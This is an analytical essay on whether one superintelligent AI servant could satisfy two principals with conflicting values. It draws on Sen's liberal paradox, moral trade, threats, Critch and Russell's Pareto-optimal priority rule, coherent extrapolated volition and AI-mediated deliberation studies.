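His example is an imaginary sect that loves paperclips. Its members are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their gardens and garages. By ordinary liberal standards, their neighbours have no more reason to complain about them than about stamp collectors. A neighbour who wants the paperclips gone anyway has a meddling preference.

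Many moral theories reach into other people's lives because they judge how good the whole world is, including the parts that belong to others. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible has a reason to regret every stack of paperclips, since the money spent on it could have made somebody happier.

Liberals don't tolerate everything that happens on private property. For example, nobody may torture a child in their own living room. Carlsmith thinks exceptions like this often protect someone on the property whose own boundaries another person is violating. So B's preference may be meddling and still be right, and A and B may disagree about who counts as a victim. If B thinks salmon count as victims, it will see A's dams much as other people see cruelty to children.

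### Worthless things and hateful things

If the paperclip lovers worked so hard that they legally came to own most of the resources of the future, Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to being invaded. A galaxy full of paperclips is no worse than an empty one to someone who finds paperclips merely worthless, but a galaxy full of a practice they find hateful would be much worse.

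Growth affects these two attitudes differently. Suppose A and B each hold half of a stock of resources, and A spends a tenth of its half on a practice B objects to. B gains one point for each unit it holds and loses *m* points for each unit A spends on the practice.

| Points B loses per unit (*m*) | B's score when the stock is 1 | B's score when the stock is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | 0.5 | 500 |
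| 1 | 0.45 | 450 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 (hateful) | −0.5 | −500 |

In the last row, B is a thousand times richer after the growth but much worse off by its own standards. Even a small *m* can have this effect if B's wants for itself are satiable, because extra resources soon stop raising B's score while the practice keeps growing.

A bigger share of the stock helps B only by leaving A less to use for the practice. If B wants the practice to exist nowhere, even 99 per cent of the stock wouldn't satisfy B at all, because A could still hold its ceremonies with the remaining 1 per cent.

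Optimists have a good answer when a disputed practice is only a means to something else. Few people want animals to suffer on factory farms. They want cheap meat, and the bioengineered substitutes that Bostrom and colleagues describe could end the practice while still giving people the food they want. But suppose A's religion requires the sacrifice of a live animal and B thinks nobody should ever perform one. However rich the servant makes A and B, it can't carry out both orders.

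### Two readers and one book

Letting each principal decide about its own affairs seems an obvious way to handle meddling preferences. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small amount of this freedom can conflict with making everyone better off. He considered two principles:

- **The Pareto principle:** if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher.
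- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people should each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether they themselves sleep on their back or their side.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather see Prude read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

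| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads the book | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads the book | 1st | 3rd |

The conflict takes three steps:

1. Prude has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
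3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

The ranking goes in a circle, so every outcome loses to another. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009), a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof that this problem isn't limited to the example. Whichever pairs of outcomes the two people control, some set of preferences produces either a circle or a direct contradiction. So no rule can respect both principles for every possible set of preferences.

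Governments could easily have preferences like these. Suppose A and B each have a wild river. Each would like to dam its own river but cares more about keeping the other's wild. If each decides about its own river, both build dams, although both would have preferred two wild rivers.

A superintelligent servant can't escape the circle by thinking harder, because no information is missing. It could, however, add an outcome that both principals prefer to all the others, such as cheap electricity without dams. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and it doesn't establish how often troublesome preferences occur. Julian Blau later proved that the conflict arises only if people have meddling preferences.

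### Giving up a right by contract

The usual reply to Sen is that people may trade their rights away. Geist points out that if both readers insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's least favourite outcome. If Prude waives his right not to read it, he gets his second choice and Lewd gets his first. Likewise, A and B could sign a treaty that keeps both rivers wild, and the servant could enforce it.

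Treaties are a good answer for rivers, since governments already sign them and anyone can see a dam, but they are less attractive for private life. Somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd hadn't bought another copy. To enforce a treaty about what A's citizens may read or how they may worship, the servant would have to watch them at home. Those citizens might also never have agreed to let A give up their freedom.

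Another approach is to limit the rights themselves. One option Saari and Petron (2019) suggest is to let a person decide only when the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This would protect A's right to collect stamps but perhaps not its right to pollute B's water. But someone has to judge how badly A's choice hurts B, and B gains by exaggerating the harm.

Sen's critics Hillinger and Lapham went further and denied any general presumption in favour of free choices that affect other people's welfare. In a 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. It would add nothing to the Pareto principle. If a shared servant followed it, A could do nothing in A's own territory that B disliked.

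A and B may describe the same act differently, A as worship and B as cruelty. Even if the servant took account of this, they might not clash less. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung included each person's own way of describing events in the definition of their rights, and found that the rights could still conflict with the Pareto principle.

Majority rule has a different fault. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If three of five principals found a festival slightly distasteful, they could ban it even if it was central to the lives of the other two. The two would then do better to offer the majority something in return for allowing the festival.

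### Trading between moral views

That offer would be a form of moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different moral views each give up something to make the world better in both their views. For example, if A cares a lot about recycling and B cares a lot about litter, B can agree to start recycling if A agrees not to litter.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes a much larger trade. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means removing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first AI powerful enough to impose its owner's values, and each has an even chance of winning. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

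The welfarists could instead propose removing only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side would then be certain to get about 60 per cent of what victory would give it.

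The gain comes from the two sides caring about different things in the same forest. If the ecologists valued every insect exactly as much as the welfarists minded its suffering, removing 60 per cent of the animals would give the welfarists 60 and leave the ecologists with 40, and the total would still be 100.

The deal also depends on what each side could expect without it. If the ecologists had a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, they would turn down a deal worth 60 to them. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect each side's power, whether or not people think that is fair. The ecologists would be in an even stronger position with a shared servant that acts only when both sides approve. They could keep every ecosystem, which is worth the full 100 to them, by withholding approval, so the welfarists would have to offer them something else.

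Even when the trade succeeds, 60 is far below the 98 or so that the weak form of the optimists' claim requires. The welfarists would have to accept 40 per cent of the suffering they wanted to end. Some parties might prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this person, half of all matter would be worth a quarter of the maximum, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. He also notes that people who refuse money for a sacred value may accept a concession on another sacred value, which fits what Ginges and colleagues found with symbolic concessions.

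A servant could carry out some moral trades that people fail to make today. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion should take some of the money they would spend opposing each other and give it to a cause both support. The idea hasn't been widely adopted. Tomasik suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that donors may care more about showing which side they are on. The servant could estimate how much each campaign achieves and set a fair rate of exchange, but that wouldn't help donors who want to be seen opposing the other side.

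Trade works best between people whose goals hardly compete. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense ideals take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies. People can also differ about when they want resources, which places matter, and how much risk to take, and each difference is an opportunity to trade. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital beings could give everyone else resources in return for treating those beings well, if good treatment requires little sacrifice.

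However, dividing the galaxies satisfies both sides only if neither hates what the other builds. If the people of the Milky Way thought the utilitarians were filling the other galaxies with abominations, they would be distressed even at that distance.

### One use of resources that serves two values

A and B can sometimes avoid dividing resources by choosing a hybrid good, which is a single use of resources that serves both their values. An example is a society in which everyone is both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a limit on how much two parties with linear preferences can gain from a hybrid good.

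Suppose A and B each own a galaxy. A wants pleasure and B wants freedom. If each uses its galaxy only for its own value, each scores 1. Now suppose they fill both galaxies with a hybrid society that each values at a fraction *q* of its ideal. Each then scores 2*q*. They gain if *q* is above a half, but even a perfect hybrid only doubles their scores.

Either side could gain at most a factor of two by conquering the other. With *q* at 0.99, each would have 99 per cent of what it would get from ruling both galaxies, which would satisfy the weak form of the claim. With *q* at 0.6, each would have 60 per cent, as in Tomasik's compromise. The result therefore depends on how good a hybrid the servant can find.

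With *n* parties, the score is *nq*, so five parties gain if the hybrid is, for each of them, more than a fifth as good as their own ideal. But serving more values at once is harder. Forethought doesn't expect a hybrid that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems to exist in most cases.

Greater capability could make hybrids worse as well as better. Forethought notes that someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants agree today about many improvements, such as better health. With enough power to pursue each ideal, the most pleasurable life might become a uniform bliss with hardly any wishes. A superintelligent servant would be much better at searching for a hybrid, but it would also improve each side's own ideal, against which *q* measures the hybrid.

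### Goods that everyone values a little

Parties can gain far more than a factor of two if they all care a little about the same thing. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the civilisations.

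If people act separately, each builds simulations and scores 1. If they all agree to build civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of them, each worth a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations, and scores 1,000. Forethought calls such things moral public goods, though they can also be called consensus goods.

If *n* people pool their resources and each values the private good *r* times as much as the shared one, each gets back *n*/*r* times the value they gave up, so pooling benefits them only if *n* is greater than *r*.

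| Number who pool | Private good worth 2 times the shared one | Private good worth 1,000 times the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Five principals with the same preferences as the million people would each get back only 0.005 of what they gave up, so they would lose by pooling their resources, however well the servant organised it. A council of five gains only if its members value the shared good more than a fifth as much as their private one, and Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible.

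A worked example by Forethought shows how much the number of people matters. In the example, the world has $100 trillion, and people have satiable wants for ordinary goods ("basics"), linear preferences for private projects, and a very weak linear preference for a shared good. The row for five principals comes from applying the same formula to a council.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
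|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Five principals who pool | $2,000 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| 10 billion people who don't pool | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people who pool | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Governments that really act for their citizens could do better, but only if people care more about the shared good than in this example, where pooling isn't worthwhile for groups of fewer than 5 billion people. If people valued private projects only a million times as much as the shared good, a country of 200 million would gain 200-fold by pooling. Forethought currently thinks taxes are the best way to organise this. But citizens might prefer a national good to a global one. A nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as the global good would gain more by pooling with a billion compatriots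 than with 10 billion people worldwide.

Large groups also face free-riding, because each person would like everyone else to pay for the shared good. Suppose a thousand people can each sign a contract to pay $1 for it, and the contract takes effect only if 900 sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, so success would be worth $9 to each. In Forethought's model, the contract still succeeds only about a third of the time, because people hope others will sign instead. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the good so that nobody would ask them to pay. Five principals could avoid most of this by requiring all five to sign, but they would usually have little to gain.

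These calculations assume linear preferences for both goods. If people instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, as many seem to do with charity today, lowering the price doesn't change how much they spend. Under some other preferences, spreading wealth among more people reduces spending on shared goods, because more people have private wants to satisfy first. Forethought is also unsure whether people will share any values, or whether the shared ones will be good, since people might all agree to punish wrongdoers excessively.

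A small council might also gain through evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which a person treats their choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. If five principals spent on things that those minds also value, they would have reason to expect a huge number of others to do the same. Forethought thinks this could work even for a dictator, but it depends on a disputed theory of decision-making and on such minds existing.

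### Threats

Someone who cares about what happens everywhere is also easy to blackmail. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, both sides think the deal improves the world.

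Threats can easily destroy more value than trade creates. Suppose A and B hold 500 units each. B gains a point for each unit it holds and loses 10 for each unit A spends on something B hates. Suppose also that a moral trade has raised B's score from 500 to 600. If A then carries out a threat using 10 units, or 2 per cent of its holding, B's score falls back to 500.

B can also lose a lot to a threat that A never carries out. B would give as many as 100 units to prevent A from misusing 10, so A could demand nearly everything B originally held by threatening to misuse 50. The principal with fewer scruples has the advantage, and Forethought worries that people with the right moral view could lose most of their resources this way.

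The figure of 10 is invented, but bad things may well outweigh good ones. Many moral views count suffering more heavily than happiness. Others limit how good the world can be but not how bad. Some bad things may take fewer resources to make than anything good enough to compensate for them. The evidence is thin, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish work that might teach people to make threats. Forethought hasn't studied the subject deeply either.

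A capable servant could make the problem worse. A human blackmailer often gains nothing by carrying out a threat after the victim refuses to pay, so the victim can hope the threat is a bluff. If A can order the servant to carry out the threat automatically, B loses that hope. B could respond by ordering the servant never to let B pay, which would make threats pointless if A learned of the order before committing to one. Each side would then have a reason to commit first.

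Pooling resources for shared goods may carry a similar risk. Forethought points out that coordination could make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. Forethought expects the group to be better off on balance by its own standards, but members who care mostly about preventing bad things might not be.

### Barring the servant from carrying out threats

If the servant acts only on orders that both principals approve, A can't use it to make something B hates, because B won't approve the order. A can still threaten to block B's projects, but carrying out the threat would deprive B of the servant's help rather than surround B with things B hates. This is an advantage of sharing one servant over having one each. But the approval rule also gives B a veto over everything A asks the servant to do, including harmless ceremonies that B happens to dislike.

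A narrower rule would let each principal run its own affairs and forbid only threats. The servant would have to distinguish a threat from an honest plan. When A says it will dam its river unless B pays, A might really want the dam. One test is whether A would still want the dam if B didn't care about it. A servant that understood A's interests could often tell, probably far better than any human court.

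But A could cheat by changing its interests. It might choose leaders who sincerely enjoyed whatever B hated most, and those leaders would pass the test. The principals could agree to judge everyone by the interests they had when they signed, though that would also penalise honest changes of mind.

OscarD, commenting on finm's forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, with each country having some influence in its "moral parliament". OscarD thinks moral trade would be easier within one such system than between two camps that had divided the universe, where threats and war would remain possible. But the system would weigh both countries' values and make the decisions itself, so it would be closer to a government than to a servant.

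The principals have to accept whatever rule is chosen. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. A principal that cares little about what others do, and is willing to do things they hate, gives up valuable leverage by agreeing. It may ask for compensation, but compensating it for not making threats is similar to giving in to one. The principals would therefore do best to agree on a ban early, before any of them knows whose values will be the easiest to exploit. As finm notes about such agreements in general, the chance to make them disappears once the uncertainty is resolved.

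## Whether more knowledge brings the principals' aims together

Uncertainty about the future can help principals agree, but ignorance also causes some of their conflicts. Suppose A wants to build a dam, believing salmon will get past it, and B opposes the dam, believing they won't. If A and B weigh salmon against electricity in the same way, they disagree only about what the fish will do, and a servant that can predict this can end the dispute. But if A would build the dam even knowing the salmon would die out, A and B disagree about ends, and a better forecast won't make them agree.

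People often can't tell whether they disagree about consequences or about values. Forethought describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. One test is to give both sides the same full account of each option's consequences and see whether they still disagree. A superintelligent servant could run this test on most disputes, as long as both principals believed its account.

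### Bets between principals who disagree about facts

Principals may have to agree on how to share a servant while they still disagree about the facts. In that case, Critch's *w*, the weight on A's score, can't stay fixed, as Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell show in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30 points, half at 20 and none at 0.

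If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, so both prefer this bet. But a robot with a fixed *w* can't carry out the bet, because it ignores the colour. It halves the cake if *w* is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

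To be Pareto optimal, the servant has to change its priorities as it learns. Let *O* be everything it has observed so far, and let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*O*) be the probability that A's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the servant had done. Let *V*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the score that A, judging by its own beliefs and the same observations, would expect from action *x*. At each step, the servant chooses the action with the highest value of

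*w* × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*O*) × *V*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*<sub>B</sub>(*O*) × *V*<sub>B</sub>(*x*).

These scores depend on what the servant will do later, so the calculation starts with the last step and works backwards. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows this rule for some starting value of *w*. A principal's priority therefore rises when its beliefs predicted the observations better than the other principal's did.

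In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with equal priorities and sees a red cake. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their priorities are now 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so Alice gets all of it. If Alice had given red a probability of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, and the robot would have halved it.

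Over many years, the same rule can transfer nearly all of one principal's influence to the other. Suppose A believes the river floods in one year out of five, B is certain it floods in one year out of two, and they start with equal priorities. A turns out to be right. After ten years with two floods, A's priority is about seven times B's, because A's beliefs gave that record a probability of 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067, and B's gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if B had instead started by treating every flood rate as equally likely.

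| Years | Floods | A's priority if B is certain | A's priority if B has an open mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 87% | 77% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 82% |
| 30 | 6 | 99.7% | 85% |

These priorities apply to everything the servant does, so B's mistake about floods also reduces B's influence over ports, power plants and the settlement of Mars. The open-minded B loses much less influence because it learns from the floods and its later predictions improve.

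B would welcome this arrangement at the start because it expects A to lose influence. After 30 years, B would much rather cancel the deal. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. This is another commitment problem, and the servant can solve it only if B can't order it to ignore the deal.

The bet also gives Alice and Bob fewer points in total: 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 if the robot halves the cake. Someone with no opinion about the colour would expect the bet to bring each of them 15 points instead of 20. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because their beliefs contradict each other.

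They would do better to find out the colour before making a deal. If both believe the same thing, their priorities stay fixed, and with equal priorities they halve the cake. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Such disagreement is hard to imagine when both trust a superintelligent adviser that knows the answer. Critch and Russell's result therefore matters most for questions the servant can't answer, and for principals who don't trust it, perhaps because they disagree about whether it is reliable.

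But learning the facts early can also prevent a beneficial agreement, because a principal that knows it will be the stronger one no longer needs an equal split as insurance.

### What principals would want if they knew more

Correcting mistakes might also change what people want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes and asks for the wrong box. In one sense Fred wants the other box, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

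He then extends the idea to moral decisions. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred understood himself better and were more like the person he wants to be, the plan would horrify him. The moral dispute between Fred and Steve's friends would therefore rest partly on Fred's mistake about himself.

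Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they want to be, and had developed further together, insofar as their wishes would then agree. He names three things that can go wrong:

- **Spread:** nobody can predict what the better-informed person would want.
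- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance:** the person of today would find it hard to understand or accept the result.

Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Stopping the AI from doing something should also take less agreement than making it act. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely instead of guessing.

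The proposal doesn't assume that everyone will converge. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory, the same for everyone, for people to discover. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, holds that the AI should act where people's wishes agree and leave the rest alone. For example, it should stop a rogue AI from killing everyone but let people choose their own pizza toppings. Leaving the choice to individuals doesn't work for the gorge, because A and B can't each choose what happens to it.

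Bargaining over the wishes that remain can also go badly. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If bargaining starts from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator, the lottery's expected value to the other 99 per cent is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would give up the whole future to avoid it.

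An obedient servant couldn't follow Yudkowsky's proposal without permission, but it could tell B what a better-informed B would want and let B decide. Yudkowsky thought humans helping their friends should do much the same, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. But he didn't think giving Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would help him.

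Principals might find it easier to agree on a method than on an answer. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would want an AI built to believe the other's figure or the average of the two, but both could accept one that works out the mass from evidence. Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has answered, and that Alice and Bob might still expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. As with the cake, whoever dislikes the answer will then want to cancel the deal. B also has an excuse for cancelling that a losing gambler lacks, because nobody can observe what a wiser B would have wanted.

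### The Habermas Machine

Researchers can't yet extrapolate anyone's wishes, but they have tested whether an AI mediator can bring people's opinions closer together. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system they call the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

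Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election to pick the best. Members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, so this doesn't show that the system could beat a professional mediator.

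Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group in the minority on a question from the percentage in the majority. This figure rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

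Participants said their views had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent of discussions and hadn't changed in 60.3 per cent. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't rise. Groups seemed to converge similarly when human mediators' statements beat the AI's, so the convergence may come from mediation in general.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

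| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Only the shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong. Opinions on Brexit, which people in Britain had argued about for years, didn't change. The most entrenched disputes between governments are probably more like Brexit than like the minimum wage.

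The study can't show whether people corrected mistakes or changed their aims. The system didn't check facts, and the discussions included no experts. Tessler and colleagues point out that some people may also have endorsed a statement because it described the disagreement fairly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a criticism by Volpe, who argued in 2025 that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with letting people deliberate for themselves. A superintelligence trained this way might become very good at finding words that A and B both accept but understand differently.

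Later work leaves open how far an AI can change people's positions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, conclude that the approach still needs advances in theory, technology and evidence. Other recent experiments tested AI conversations without a mediator:

- Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans prepare for discussions in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions were better argued and more respectful than those of people who had watched an unrelated video or reflected alone. The improvement was largest in groups that disagreed.
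- In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked about politics with a chatbot that represented one of the two parties. Polarisation was lower when the chatbot defied expectations, either by representing their own party and disagreeing with them or by representing the other party and agreeing with them.
- In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an AI partner moved people's positions towards the other side more than a task without AI did, but only when people argued for what they already believed.

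These systems were much weaker than a superintelligence, and most of the conversations were short. The results suggest that AI can make opponents more respectful towards each other. This would help A and B, since they would be less likely to reject a good deal out of anger, but they could still want different things.

### Why aims might drift apart

People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that this is largely because these goods serve many different ends. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and they agree much less about that.

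Suppose A and B each list the improvements they want in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing common diseases and ending extreme poverty, but they would have less in common further down. A superintelligent servant would finish the shared items quickly, so A and B would reach their disagreements sooner. Optimists can reply that the shared items include most of what people argue and suffer over today.

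Some of the agreement we see today may also come from pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a servant made A and B so rich that neither needed the other's trade or approval, they would have less reason to conform.

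Liberal values may have spread over the past few centuries because people become wiser as they learn, which is another reason for hope. Forethought thinks they may instead have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies that needed human workers. Neither cause would necessarily keep spreading them after a superintelligence had replaced those workers.

Longer reflection might not bring A's and B's aims together either. Two people who set out from the same place in directions that differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but almost two miles apart after 100 miles. Humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present closeness is weak evidence that they would stay close if a superintelligence helped them reflect further. Forethought adds that people may also diverge because they alter their own minds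 and consult AI advisers with different personalities. Sharing one servant would at least give A and B the same adviser.

Even people who reach the same moral theory can disagree about how to apply it. Suppose A and B both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such unsettled details free parameters. If there are no objective moral facts, A and B could settle them differently without either making a mistake.

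If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might find them and explain them to A and B. But A and B might not care enough to act on them. If believing a moral truth does make people want to act on it, a principal could protect its present aims by refusing to listen. People who avoid conversations about how much they should give to charity may already be doing this.

Many principals wouldn't ask for this sort of advice. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom whether it is wrong. It also imagines someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that, after long reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's, but they would probably still buy the present.

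These arguments are stronger against the claim Forethought examines, that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, than against the optimists' claim. The optimists' claim requires only that A's and B's aims be similar enough for one servant to satisfy both, and A and B can trade over some of the differences that remain.

### Small differences pursued to the extreme

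A small difference in values may matter much more when a superintelligence is searching for the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky claims that human value is fragile, so an AI with slightly wrong goals could ruin the future by leaving out one part of it, such as the dislike of endless repetition. Carlsmith asks why this argument wouldn't apply equally to other humans.

He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share the route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them, but further on one goes to Richmond and another goes the opposite way to Warm Springs. Similarly, people with different moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they might want completely different things if they could rearrange the galaxies. Classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while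 negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

A simple model shows when this would be a problem. Suppose A and B score a very large number of options, and their scores follow a bell curve with correlation *r*. A correlation of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means one's score doesn't help predict the other's. The servant could choose A's favourite option or the one with the highest combined score. The table shows the share of their own best result that each principal can expect, counting an average option as zero.

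| Correlation | B's share if the servant picks A's favourite | Each side's share if it picks the best combined option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |

The last column is √((1 + *r*)/2). None of these shares depends on how many options there are, so searching harder doesn't by itself turn a small difference into a large one. If their correlation is above roughly 0.92, A and B could each get 98 per cent, which is about what the weak form of the optimists' claim requires. The danger is that the correlation might be 0.99 among familiar options and close to zero among the strange ones that only a superintelligence could create.

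Carlsmith says the argument needs a better account of when and why such correlations break down. He doesn't endorse its bleakest conclusion, that each person should trust nobody else with power, including their own future self. He thinks many humans would create a much better future than an AI whose only goal was paperclips. But he calls the idea that human values will converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

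### Limited wants and care for others

One reply is that human values saturate. If A and B each need only a limited amount of what they want, neither has a reason to push the servant towards the extreme options they disagree about. A might be nearly satisfied by a thousand flourishing cities and indifferent to whether anyone filled the next galaxy with bliss.

This reply works for people whose wants are all limited. It fails for anyone who also has a want that never saturates, like the principal that starts building monuments once it is rich enough. So even if selfish wants saturate and people then act mainly on impartial ones, A and B may still disagree, because their impartial aims may differ. Carlsmith includes this shift from selfish to impartial wants among the convenient hypotheses that still need evidence.

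A better reply is that people care about one another's wishes. If A wants B to have what B wants, A's aims partly follow B's, even on options that nobody has imagined yet. This holds for both even if their own wants have a correlation of zero, as long as each also gives some weight to how well the other does by the other's own standards.

| Weight on the other's own wants, compared with 1 for one's own | Correlation between their full aims | Each side's share from the best combined option |
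|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.66 | 0.92 | 98% |

Even moderate care helps a lot, but to reach 98 per cent, each principal would have to care about the other's wants roughly two thirds as much as its own. Many people care this much about their families, but rival governments rarely care this much about each other.

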